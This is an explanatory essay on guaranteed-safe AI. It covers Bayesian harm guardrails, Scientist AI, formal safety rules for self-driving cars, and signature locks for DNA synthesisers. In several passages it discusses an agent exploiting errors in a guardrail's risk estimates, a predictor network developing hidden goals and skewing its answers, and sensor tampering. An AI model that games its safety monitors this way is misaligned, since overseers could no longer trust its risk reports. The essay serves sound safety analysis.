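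The posterior of the true theory may no longer approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any δ, the probability is at least 1 − δ that it never falls below δ times its prior. The proof uses the fact that the expected value of one divided by this posterior never rises. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to a share price that isn't expected to rise. If such a share had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could buy it, wait for the rise and profit on average, which contradicts the assumption.

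The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The main theorem is then:

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

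This result is strong because a single δ covers every possible action and the whole future, whereas the per-step error bound weakened with every step. A planner therefore cannot get around the bound by searching for the action on which the theories are most wrong. The result depends on exact posteriors and on the true theory being on the list.

### An example with three theories

Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant proposes to heat a tank. According to theory A the mixture is stable, according to B it is slightly unstable, and according to C it contains a contaminant that will probably make it explode.

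| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Kept if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 1 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 / 0.99 ≈ 0.091 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 / 1.00 = 0.01 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.009 = 0.0108, or about 0.011. The worst case is 0.01 if the guardrail drops C and 0.9 if it keeps C. A plant with a limit of 0.05 would therefore heat the tank only if the guardrail drops C.

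The choice of α depends on the priors and on how much confidence the operators want. Suppose the three theories started with equal priors of 1/3. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The operators can choose 0.015, which drops C and gives a bound of 0.01. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, which keeps C and gives a bound of 0.9. The bound jumps at 97% confidence because, if C were true, there would be at most a 3% chance of its posterior ever falling as low as 0.01. A small increase in the required confidence can therefore make the bound ninety times larger without any change in the tank.

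The rule for independent data would pick C in any case, since C has by far the largest product, and would return 0.9. The paper also gives a weaker bound that keeps every theory and divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the true theory. Here that bound is 0.54 at 95% confidence and 2.7 at 99%, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1.

A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it also requires a lower α. With a million equally probable theories, 95% confidence requires an α below 5 in 100 million, so many more pessimistic theories remain under consideration.

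Data can't separate theories that have agreed about everything so far, so some of them survive however much data arrives. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which this can help. In one theory, "harm" means that harm occurs, and in another it means that a sensor records harm. The two agree until the sensor fails or someone tampers with it, and until then the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories, so if the true theory counts tampering as harmful, the AI system can avoid tampering even the first time.

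But the same thing happens with a theory that predicts disaster the first time anyone opens a certain valve. If nobody has opened the valve, nothing has refuted the theory. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems, since simple theories that fit any amount of data may still wrongly predict harm from safe actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent, but they have no bound on how much the excess caution would reduce the agent's usefulness.

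### The exploding slot machine

Their experiment uses a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random set of ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists are the theories, and they start with equal priors. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of a typical machine's best arm, so an agent that seeks high rewards risks an explosion. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each setting.

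They compared guardrails based on the two theorems with one that used the plain average over theories and one that had access to the hidden list. Each blocked any action whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeded a limit. With a low limit, the guardrail with the hidden list and the one using the average both kept explosions at or near zero. With a limit of 0.1, even the guardrail with the hidden list let many machines explode. This is expected, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

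The results for the main theorem's guardrail depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. The game violates the assumptions of the guardrail for independent data, which was about as cautious as the main theorem's guardrail with a low α.

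A separate test measured how often the bound held when the agent pulled arms at random and nothing stopped it. With 1,024 equal priors, the theorem guarantees that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is informative only if α is below about 0.001. For larger values, the bound held much more often than guaranteed. But for actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, the bound was usually too low when α was large. It held so often overall because of the less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

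The experiment fairly tests the trade-off between caution and usefulness, but it can't test the premise critics dispute, because the true theory was always among the 1,024 considered and the computer could calculate every posterior exactly.

### When no candidate is true

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on that premise, and an appendix shows how badly inference can fail without it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior probability are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on the 70% theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads is ordinary, yet it gives odds of more than 10^36 to 1 in favour of a false theory. As the tosses continue, the posterior never stops swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty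 in the other.

A weaker result still holds for independent data: the posterior concentrates on the candidates whose predictions are closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy (the two coin theories are equally close). This doesn't restore the bound on harm, because a theory can predict everyday observations better than its rivals and still be wrong about a rare, harmful event.

Suppose nobody in the chemical plant example had thought of a contaminant. Theories A and B would then have posteriors of about 0.91 and 0.09, and the guardrail's risk estimate would never exceed 0.01, however small the operators made α. Adding a "none of the above" theory wouldn't help much, because Bayes' rule can't update the probability of a theory that makes no predictions.

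To get around this problem, the paper suggests working with partial theories, much as people cautiously consider what could go wrong before making a risky decision. A bound based on partial theories might not need any single theory to be right about the whole world. The paper lists this as an open problem too.

### When a neural network estimates the posterior

Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over theories of any realistic size, so Bengio and colleagues plan to train neural networks to estimate them. Small errors in these estimates can have large effects on the reported risk. Suppose the chemical plant's operators want 99% confidence and set α to 0.003. If the network estimates theory C's posterior as 0.002 instead of 0.01, the guardrail drops C, and the reported risk falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

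The guardrail also has to find the most pessimistic surviving theory among far too many to check one by one. If it misses that theory, its maximum probability of harm will be too low, so an incomplete search can only make an action look safer. Bengio and colleagues say identifying the surviving theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

They also worry that the agent might learn to exploit weaknesses in the network's risk estimates. The theorem rules this out only for exact posteriors, so with a network, we again face the problem of a planner that exploits errors. A safety margin could cover the network's mistakes, but someone would have to justify its size, presumably by testing.

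### Scientist AI

A network that estimates risks might also develop goals of its own and skew its answers to serve them. Bengio's group has focused most of its later work on this danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a goal-free system that could speed up research and act as a guardrail on AI agents. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. LawZero's overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

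*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents the formal case. It describes a network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. The training data separate facts from claims. For example, they record that the Flat Earth Society made a certain statement in 2025, and the network has to work out whether the statement is true. Developers also never reward the network for what happens after someone uses its answers, so training does not directly encourage it to steer events.

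The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

When untrained predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that such a C exists. The hard part is showing that the product of R and C is small, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either number in practice.

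Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. That caution is necessary because errors often have a common cause. For example, a predictor that underrates slow manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 turns. They accept that such a systematic error would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare and see nothing in the training that would favour it.

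Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't narrow the gap between model and world. The 2026 paper still requires at least one of the candidate models to be correct. It defends this requirement by letting the models use ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. It also defines a dangerous predictor by the harm expected under the posterior, not by the harm that would actually occur. According to the paper, its theorems don't settle the separate question of whether the posterior reflects the real hazards. The paper must also assume that the combined risk from many releases, each of which passes the guardrail, is acceptable.

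The guardrail has also changed from using the worst case among the plausible theories to using the network's single estimate of the probability of harm, which approximates the average over theories. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too far above the odds of harm from giving no answer. For the chemical plant, the starting estimate is 0.011 instead of 0.9. This avoids much of the excess caution but gives up the 2024 theorem's protection when the true theory has a low posterior.

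The 2026 paper proposes experiments but reports none. The accompanying announcement, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". It also says the result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

### Where the gap goes

With the Bayesian guardrail, the gap between model and world lies in the choice of candidate theories and their priors. This is still an improvement on relying on a single model, because engineers only need the true theory to be among their candidates. If chemists know the handful of contaminants that could have got into a tank, they can list them all, and the assumption that the list includes the truth is about as secure as their chemistry.

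A guardrail that works in every context, which is the larger goal, would need an enormous list of theories. A common choice of prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, roughly a sentence and a half of plain text, its prior is about 1 in 10^301, and α has to be even smaller. The guardrail must then keep every theory that predicts disaster unless the data have refuted it by that margin. Lengthening the list makes it less likely to omit the true theory, but may lead the guardrail to block nearly everything. Dickson's objection therefore still applies, though critics now have to name a possibility that the list omits or show that the true theory's prior is too small for the bound to be useful.

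## Self-driving cars: proofs that depend on assumptions about traffic

Both sides use self-driving cars as evidence. A car's motion follows basic physics, which suits a proof, but the car shares the road with people, weather and other machines that its engineers don't control. Dalrymple and colleagues use a self-driving car as one of the worked examples in their position paper. Dickson considers these cars a fair test of the whole approach because they rely heavily on machine learning, lives are at risk, and companies have already spent a great deal on making them safe.

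### What the 2024 paper proposes

In the example, the specification is a *rulebook*, a set of rules with an order of priority. Not hitting a pedestrian might outrank staying in lane, and some pairs of rules might have no ranking. A rule can be a yes-or-no condition, a quantity to keep low, or a limit on a probability. The world model is a set of scenarios. Each describes the car's parts, the other road users and their behavior, the road layout, the time of day, the weather, and what the people involved want. Experts write some of this and the rest comes from data. Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the model to be probabilistic.

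The car has to satisfy the full rulebook only within these scenarios. Runtime monitors check whether the scenarios' assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if the car is about to leave the scenarios. The backup has a smaller core specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. For example, the main system might have to obey every traffic law and reach its destination, while the backup only has to stop without hitting anything. The example therefore doesn't require a car that can never crash.

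Dickson replies that formal verification in this industry proves properties of the models in the car's computer, which are little more than rough approximations. No car ships with a guarantee that it won't crash, and he doesn't expect one to. He does expect formal methods to help save thousands of lives a year, by having the onboard computer generate and check proofs about its approximate model as the car drives. This is close to what the 2024 paper describes, so the two sides disagree less about cars than about what to call the result and whether a similar approach could work for more serious dangers.

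Dickson supports his case with the work of Sanjit Seshia, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) explain why traffic is harder to deal with than the usual subjects of verification. To verify a device driver (the software that runs a printer, say), engineers can assume that its surroundings may do anything within stated limits, and prove that the software still works correctly. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they may not even be able to list the variables that matter. If they are cautious and allow for too much, the verifier will report so many impossible failures that its results become useless.

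Seshia and colleagues propose looking for assumptions that are enough to prove the car safe and that the car can check as it drives. Ideally these would be the weakest assumptions that suffice, but weak assumptions may be hard to check, so engineers may have to settle for stronger ones. When they proposed this, Seshia and colleagues had managed to extract such assumptions only in simple cases.

### A rule for following distance

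The best-known formal rule for self-driving cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who all worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They aim to prove that the car never *causes* an accident, as long as other drivers stay within reasonable limits. They don't try to guarantee that it is never in one, because a car with traffic on every side can't stop other cars from hitting it, and a rule against ever being in that position would keep it off the road.

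RSS has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way when others fail to give it, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The first leads to a minimum distance between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The terms are:

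- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car will accelerate during that time
- b_r, the least braking the rear car will then apply
- b_f, the most braking the front car will apply.

In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is accelerating as hard as it can. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², then

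d = 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 m.

When the gap falls to this distance, the rear car must make the "proper response" defined in RSS. Within the response time, it must start braking at b_r or harder, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then use induction to extend the proof to a journey of any length. The car starts with a safe gap, each proper response ends without a collision, and the next episode again starts with a safe gap.

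The proof doesn't require predicting what the driver in front will do, because it covers any behaviour up to braking at 8 m/s². This is a sound over-approximation for any driver who stays within that limit. At 30 m/s, the 83 m bound is a gap of 2.8 seconds, which is longer than the two-second rule of thumb but still drivable. The claim that cautious models only give useless bounds is therefore too strong, at least for this hazard.

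The distance depends heavily on what the engineers assume about braking:

| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m |
| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 125 m |
| 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 106 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 139 m |

Suppose a wet road cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², but the car still keeps a gap of 83 m. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car will run into it at about 57 km/h. The theorem still holds, but its premise is false here because it assumes that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more.

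Rain usually weakens the front car's braking too, which shortens the distance needed, but nobody can count on this. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a car that brakes hard on a strip of road cleared of snow, while the car behind it, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that their parameters are assumptions about other road users, and that they can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. If engineers assume no limit on how hard the car in front can brake, that assumption is very unlikely to fail, but the car must then treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should choose the values. Assumptions that a regulator has approved may still be false on a given road.

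Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* is less careful. It claims that a car under RSS will "never cause an accident", but predicts in the same passage that such cars would be responsible for accidents at a thousandth of the human rate. The second claim is more plausible because it allows for failures the theorem doesn't cover.

### Errors in the proof and gaps in the model

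The original derivation of the formula mistakenly assumed that the rear car travels for the whole response time at the speed it reaches only at the end, after accelerating. This made the minimum distance too long by ½aρ², or about 40 cm in the example above, so the error did no harm. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, credits Thusitha Parakrama, an engineer at a car-parts company, with finding the error and announcing it on LinkedIn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues later corrected it.

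Koopman and colleagues found a more dangerous case. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision that happens while both are still moving. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s², the front car brakes at no more than 4 m/s², and the other values stay the same. The formula gives a distance of zero, because the rear car needs so much less room to stop. But the front car slows down while the rear car is still responding, so the rear car needs a gap of about 2.4 m to avoid a collision. The published proof excludes this case, because it relies on the assumption that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. An engineer would look for that assumption in the statement of the result, but it appears in the middle of the proof instead.

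A machine-checked proof makes this kind of oversight much harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) proves the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. It states the assumption about braking as one of its starting conditions. Strauss and Mitsch proved the rule for every controller that stays within its limits, showed that particular controllers meet this condition, and translated those controllers into Python code that the proof still applies to.

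A theorem prover cannot check whether the braking figures are right for a particular road. Koopman and colleagues, in a project that Intel funded and an Intel employee joined, list ways the figures can be wrong. The rear car may have hot, wet or worn brakes. Gravity works against the brakes on a downhill slope, and a car in a tight bend has less grip left for stopping. The driver ahead may have fitted better brakes or tyres, or may hit a boulder that has fallen onto the road and stop far more abruptly than any brakes allow. A car may also slide backwards down an icy hill into the one following it.

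Assuming a single worst case for all these conditions would make the car useless. Koopman and colleagues calculate following distances for two cars at 25 m/s with different braking abilities. The distances range from 1.4 m, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes, to 727 m, for a car on ice behind one that can stop almost at once. A car that always assumed the worst case would have to leave a 727 m gap even on a dry summer's day, which other drivers would not tolerate.

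Koopman and colleagues therefore divide driving conditions into small regions, such as dry, flat road or icy hills, and calculate a safe distance for the worst case in each. The car estimates which region it is in from the weather, its map and its sensors, and assumes the more dangerous region when there are signs of it. For example, near-freezing weather and a bridge ahead would be enough for it to assume ice. Although they admit that this may look like moving the uncertainty around, the method separates what engineers can prove, that the car is safe in a region, from what they can only estimate, that it has picked the right one. The car also needs the long distances only when there are signs of ice.

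### How a monitor notices a false premise

A runtime monitor can check whether the car is still behaving as the proof assumes. Strauss and Mitsch build one with a method called ModelPlex. Before the car drives, they use the theorem prover to turn the model into a formula of ordinary arithmetic that relates two sets of measurements, one taken shortly after the other. On the road, the monitor fills in the measured positions, speeds and accelerations. If the formula is true, the model allows the car to move from the first state to the second, so the proof covers the second state too. If it is false, the car has done something the model rules out, and the proof no longer applies.

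Suppose the car starts braking at 30 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s² or more, it will slow to 28 m/s or less after half a second. On the wet road, the monitor reads 28.5 m/s and raises the alarm.

A cruising car doesn't use its brakes, so they can lose a quarter of their force without any measurement showing it. If the car next brakes in an emergency, the alarm comes too late. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car could test its brakes now and then. If it detected the loss early, slowing from 30 to about 26 m/s would make its 83 m gap long enough again, even with the weaker brakes.

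Some assumptions can't be tested in advance. Nobody can measure how hard the car in front can brake until it brakes, and by then it is too late for the rear car to widen the gap. The monitor also relies on the car's sensors. If they miss a lorry parked in the lane, the monitor's calculations will be correct only for an empty road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with missed objects by using at least two independent sensing systems. They argue that this would let them show a fatality rate of one in a billion hours with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number of hours. If each of two systems fails in at most 1 hour in 32,000, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour at most once in a billion hours. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 32,000 with 95% confidence takes about 95,000 hours without a failure. But the one-in-a-billion rate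 depends entirely on the systems failing independently, and heavy spray can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same moment.

### Short periods and a safe fallback

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. For a car, this period can be a few seconds. It is much easier to be right about the next few seconds of traffic than about a whole journey.

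But the period has to be long enough for the fallback to finish, so engineers can't make it as short as they like. In the example with braking of 4 m/s², the rear car may need 8.4 seconds and 139 m to stop. The premise about grip therefore has to hold on 139 m of road that the tyres haven't touched yet. A long drive also contains thousands of these periods, and the per-step error bound gets weaker with each one unless the monitor detects the errors in time.

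A moving car also can't just switch off its controller, so it needs a second one to bring it to safety. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) applies RSS to the design Ammann describes, which pairs an advanced controller with a cautious one. The cautious controller takes over when the gap is no longer safe, carries out the proper response, and hands back control once the gap is comfortably safe. The proof only has to cover the cautious controller and the condition for switching.

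A fallback helps most if it doesn't depend on the premise that has just failed. On the wet road, the RSS fallback is to brake, but the failed premise is that the car can brake hard enough. Slowing down in advance protects better because a slow car needs little grip to stop. At 108 km/h, a car that can brake at only 1 m/s² on ice may need 511 m to stop if it was accelerating when the danger appeared. At 20 km/h, the same car needs 28 m. Koopman and colleagues suggest that early self-driving cars could stay below 20 km/h in many conditions, because they could stop quickly and pedestrians seldom die when hit at that speed. Engineers could then raise the limit for one set of conditions at a time.

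RSS guarantees safety only if both cars brake as assumed, so it needs the monitoring that Hatfield-Dodds thought a real guarantee would make pointless. Engineers need the theorem to know which quantities to monitor and which values are safe, and they can only tell whether it applies to the road the car is on by monitoring those quantities.

The objection still partly holds, because a monitor can check only whether a condition holds now, while the theorem assumes it will hold for the next eight seconds. The car has to rely on estimates of the road ahead and of other cars' brakes.

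### What the mileage shows

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed RSS partly because they thought mileage could never prove a car safe. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or per 30 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. A fleet with that same rate would still have a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without a fatal accident, so it takes about 90 million such miles to be 95% confident that a fleet does better. They expected the public to demand a rate a thousand times lower, which would multiply the required mileage by a thousand. Strictly speaking, any change to the planning software would also reset the count to zero.

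Driverless fleets have nevertheless driven enough miles to provide substantial evidence about their safety. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its robotaxis with human drivers in the same places. They counted only miles driven with no one at the wheel, up to January 2025. The robotaxis had significantly fewer crashes with a reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a death or suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%).

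The comparison does not test deaths separately because they are too rare. Even if a fleet drove 56.7 million miles without a fatal accident, that would only establish with 95% confidence that its fatal accident rate was below one per 19 million miles. That limit is higher than the human rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume.

The Waymo figures are evidence about the whole car in real traffic, including its sensors, its tyres and people's odd behaviour around it, whether or not anyone thought to model them. They also count crashes regardless of who was to blame, while RSS only concerns crashes that the car causes. No proof about following distance could show any of this. But the miles were driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where cars seldom meet snow, so they provide little evidence about icy roads, for which Koopman and colleagues got a following distance of 727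 m. Engineers can use the RSS formula to work out the distance for ice before any car has driven on it. The theorem also covers a new version of the software from its first day, provided that it still follows the rule, and emergencies so rare that a fleet may never have met them.

The theorem also lets engineers test its premises separately. They can measure a car's braking on a wet track repeatedly, without waiting for real emergencies. To find out how hard other people brake, they need records from real traffic, which a fleet collects every day.

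## DNA synthesisers: predicting harm or checking permission

Engineers of self-driving cars can define a collision in metres and seconds, but harm from a piece of DNA is much harder to define because it depends on what the molecule does inside a living body and what people do with it. A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a string of letters in a computer file. Companies run these machines and post the DNA to customers, and laboratories can buy benchtop models. Biologists need synthetic DNA for research and medicine, but someone could order the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen.

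Both sides of the argument about guaranteed-safe AI use DNA synthesisers as an example, but they often have different guarantees in mind. The 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues includes a worked example of an AI "bioengineering agent" that checks each sequence before a machine makes it. The specification requires the agent to reject sequences that could help to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept sequences that could benefit human health. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The agent must verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

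In the discussion under Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote both the 2023 and 2024 papers, agreed that nobody can yet tell automatically whether a sequence is harmful. He defended a much simpler aim, which was to prove that the synthesiser makes only sequences that an authorised body has approved with a digital signature.

Suppose a laboratory wants an enzyme that nobody has made before. The guarantee in the 2024 example requires a model to predict what the enzyme could do to people, while Omohundro's requires only that the machine check whether the file carries a valid signature.

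### Simulating a human body

Dickson's second and third challenges concern predicting harm. The second is that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. A DNA sequence might do harm as the genome of a new virus, for example, or because someone inserts it into human cells. Dickson argues that even for viruses alone, predicting precisely how a new one will affect people requires simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years.

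He compares this with a simulation that researchers at the University of Illinois published in 2022, which covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single cell of about 2 billion atoms. The cell was a "minimal cell", a bacterium stripped of nearly every gene it could live without. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating them all for one year would take about a billion billion times as many cell-minutes, and human cells are far larger than bacteria.

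The third challenge is that a simulation needs data about its starting conditions. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about one millionth of the whole. The map took years and filled 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct its errors by hand. At the same rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

Both fields have advanced since Dickson wrote. The Illinois group has simulated the minimal cell's whole life cycle, which lasts about 100 minutes, and the FlyWire consortium has mapped the complete brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons. But a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, so simulating a whole person is still far from possible.

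In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that requiring synthesisers to prove their DNA safe for humans amounts to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists can't yet say what all the DNA in a human body does, and he roughly estimates that 40% of the RNA is unexplained. They recently found RNA in the gut that assembles itself into regular shapes, and they have little idea what it is for. He adds that a proof would also need quantum chemistry. His point is more damaging than Dickson's figures, because faster computers would not help a modeller who doesn't know what to put in the model.

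Dickson complains that the 2024 paper leaves the problem of starting conditions to a footnote and offers no solution. The footnote concedes that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, but it does propose, in one sentence, inferring the missing facts from observations and allowing for whatever uncertainty remains. That is reasonable, but for an unfamiliar sequence the remaining uncertainty may be nearly total.

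### Whether a cautious bound needs a simulation

Dickson assumes that the agent needs a precise prediction, but the 2024 example only asks for an upper limit on risk, and people can often set a limit without simulating anything. Omohundro gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the spring has stiffness k and the weight is x from its resting point and moving at speed v, its total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

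The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight always stays within 10 cm of its resting point. Friction only reduces the movement. We can establish this limit without calculating where the weight will be at any particular time.

Another commenter doubted that such neat simplifications exist for complex neural networks, and the same doubt applies to biology. No law like the conservation of energy limits how harmful an unfamiliar sequence can be. Still, biologists have cruder ways to be cautious. For example, toxicologists commonly set a safe daily intake for a chemical in food by dividing the highest dose that did animals no harm by 100. They don't simulate a human body, and they accept that the factor of 100 is a judgement.

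For DNA, the most cautious rule would be to reject every sequence, but this would meet only the first half of the specification, since the agent must also accept useful sequences. A less drastic rule would accept only sequences that laboratories have already used without harm. As with the robot arm's movements, 30,000 uses without harm would support a risk per use below 1 in 10,000. But if customers place 100,000 such orders a year, that still allows an average of ten harmful ones. To keep the chance of any harm in a year below 1%, the risk per order would have to be below 1 in 10 million, and showing this by counting would take about 30 million harmless uses.

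Biologists can often do better than counting, because they know why a sequence is harmless. For example, the jellyfish gene that laboratories use to make cells glow green doesn't contain the instructions for a virus. An expert can check that without knowing what the other genes in a human body do. On the 2024 paper's scale, this is a level 3 world model, one that human experts have fully audited. Dickson suspected that a weak guarantee would take nearly as much modelling as a strong one, but for familiar sequences this seems wrong.

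He and Hatfield-Dodds have a much stronger case with new sequences. A cautious agent has to reject any sequence nobody understands, and researchers often order a sequence to find out what it does. Omohundro accepts this restriction. He thinks people should be extremely conservative where nobody can tell what is safe, and that whoever creates a system should have to demonstrate its safety. But like a car that always keeps a 727 m gap, an agent that rejects most new research is of little use to the laboratories it serves.

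Another problem with the 2024 example is that it bounds the risk of harmful *applications* using a world model that covers only molecules and disease. Better biology wouldn't solve this, because whether a customer uses a sequence to develop a vaccine or a weapon depends on the customer's intentions. The paper's own definition requires the world model to include every future effect that bears on the specification, so this one would have to include those intentions too.

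### A lock that checks signatures

Omohundro's proposal avoids this biology. A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The signing body keeps one key secret and publishes the other. To approve a sequence, it calculates a signature from the secret key and the text of the sequence. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact text. If someone changes a single letter of the sequence, the check fails.

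The specification for the machine is then short:

if the machine makes sequence x, then x has a valid signature.

The permission rule doesn't mention harm, viruses or human cells. The world model only has to describe the machine: the chip that checks signatures, its software, and the valves and pumps that the chip controls. Tegmark and Omohundro call this arrangement a *provable contract*, meaning secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it allows a physical action. They compare it with blockchain "smart contracts".

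One commenter under Dickson's post, a self-described great proponent of software that carries its own proofs, explained why this narrower property is much easier to prove. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that depends only on the program. Proving that the program will never trigger an unknown fault in another computer on the internet is much harder, because the prover would need to know about every other computer. He thought proving a piece of DNA harmless was the same problem in a setting that was much less well understood.

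The lock still rests on premises, the first of which is that nobody can forge a signature. Cryptographers have not proved this for the usual methods, which depend on certain calculations being too hard to reverse. Omohundro himself calls some of these assumptions "dicey". He notes that quantum computers would break several of them and that the American standards agency NIST has announced three replacement standards intended to withstand quantum attacks. He suggests treating the assumptions as explicit axioms and keeping them as few as possible.

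The second premise is that nobody can bypass the chip. The 2024 paper acknowledges that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is *tamper detection*. If sensors inside the device detect signs of interference, such as unusual temperatures, pressures or electric fields, the device erases its secret keys (zeroisation). Designers can make the machine unusable without its keys, so that tampering disables it. Omohundro compares the hardware to the Secure Enclave, the protected part of the chip in Apple's devices.

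Sensitive detectors also raise false alarms, and Tegmark and Omohundro warn that someone could trigger the erasure on purpose to disable machines. They would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but they list this among their unsolved challenge problems. Such a proof would need a model of everything an attacker could do to a physical object, so Dickson's first challenge applies here too, on a smaller scale. However, a sealed box is far easier to model than a human body, and its designers can choose materials and layouts that simplify the model.

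### Who signs

A perfect lock only ensures that the machine makes what the signing body has approved. Harm can still occur if the machine makes something unsigned, or if someone signs a harmful sequence, so

P(harm) ≤ P(the machine makes something unsigned) + P(a signed sequence does harm).

If the lock fails once in a billion orders and the signers make a harmful mistake once in 10,000, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000 per order, and a better lock would hardly reduce it. The objections about unknown biology apply fully to the signers' mistakes, because the signers know no more microbiology than anyone else.

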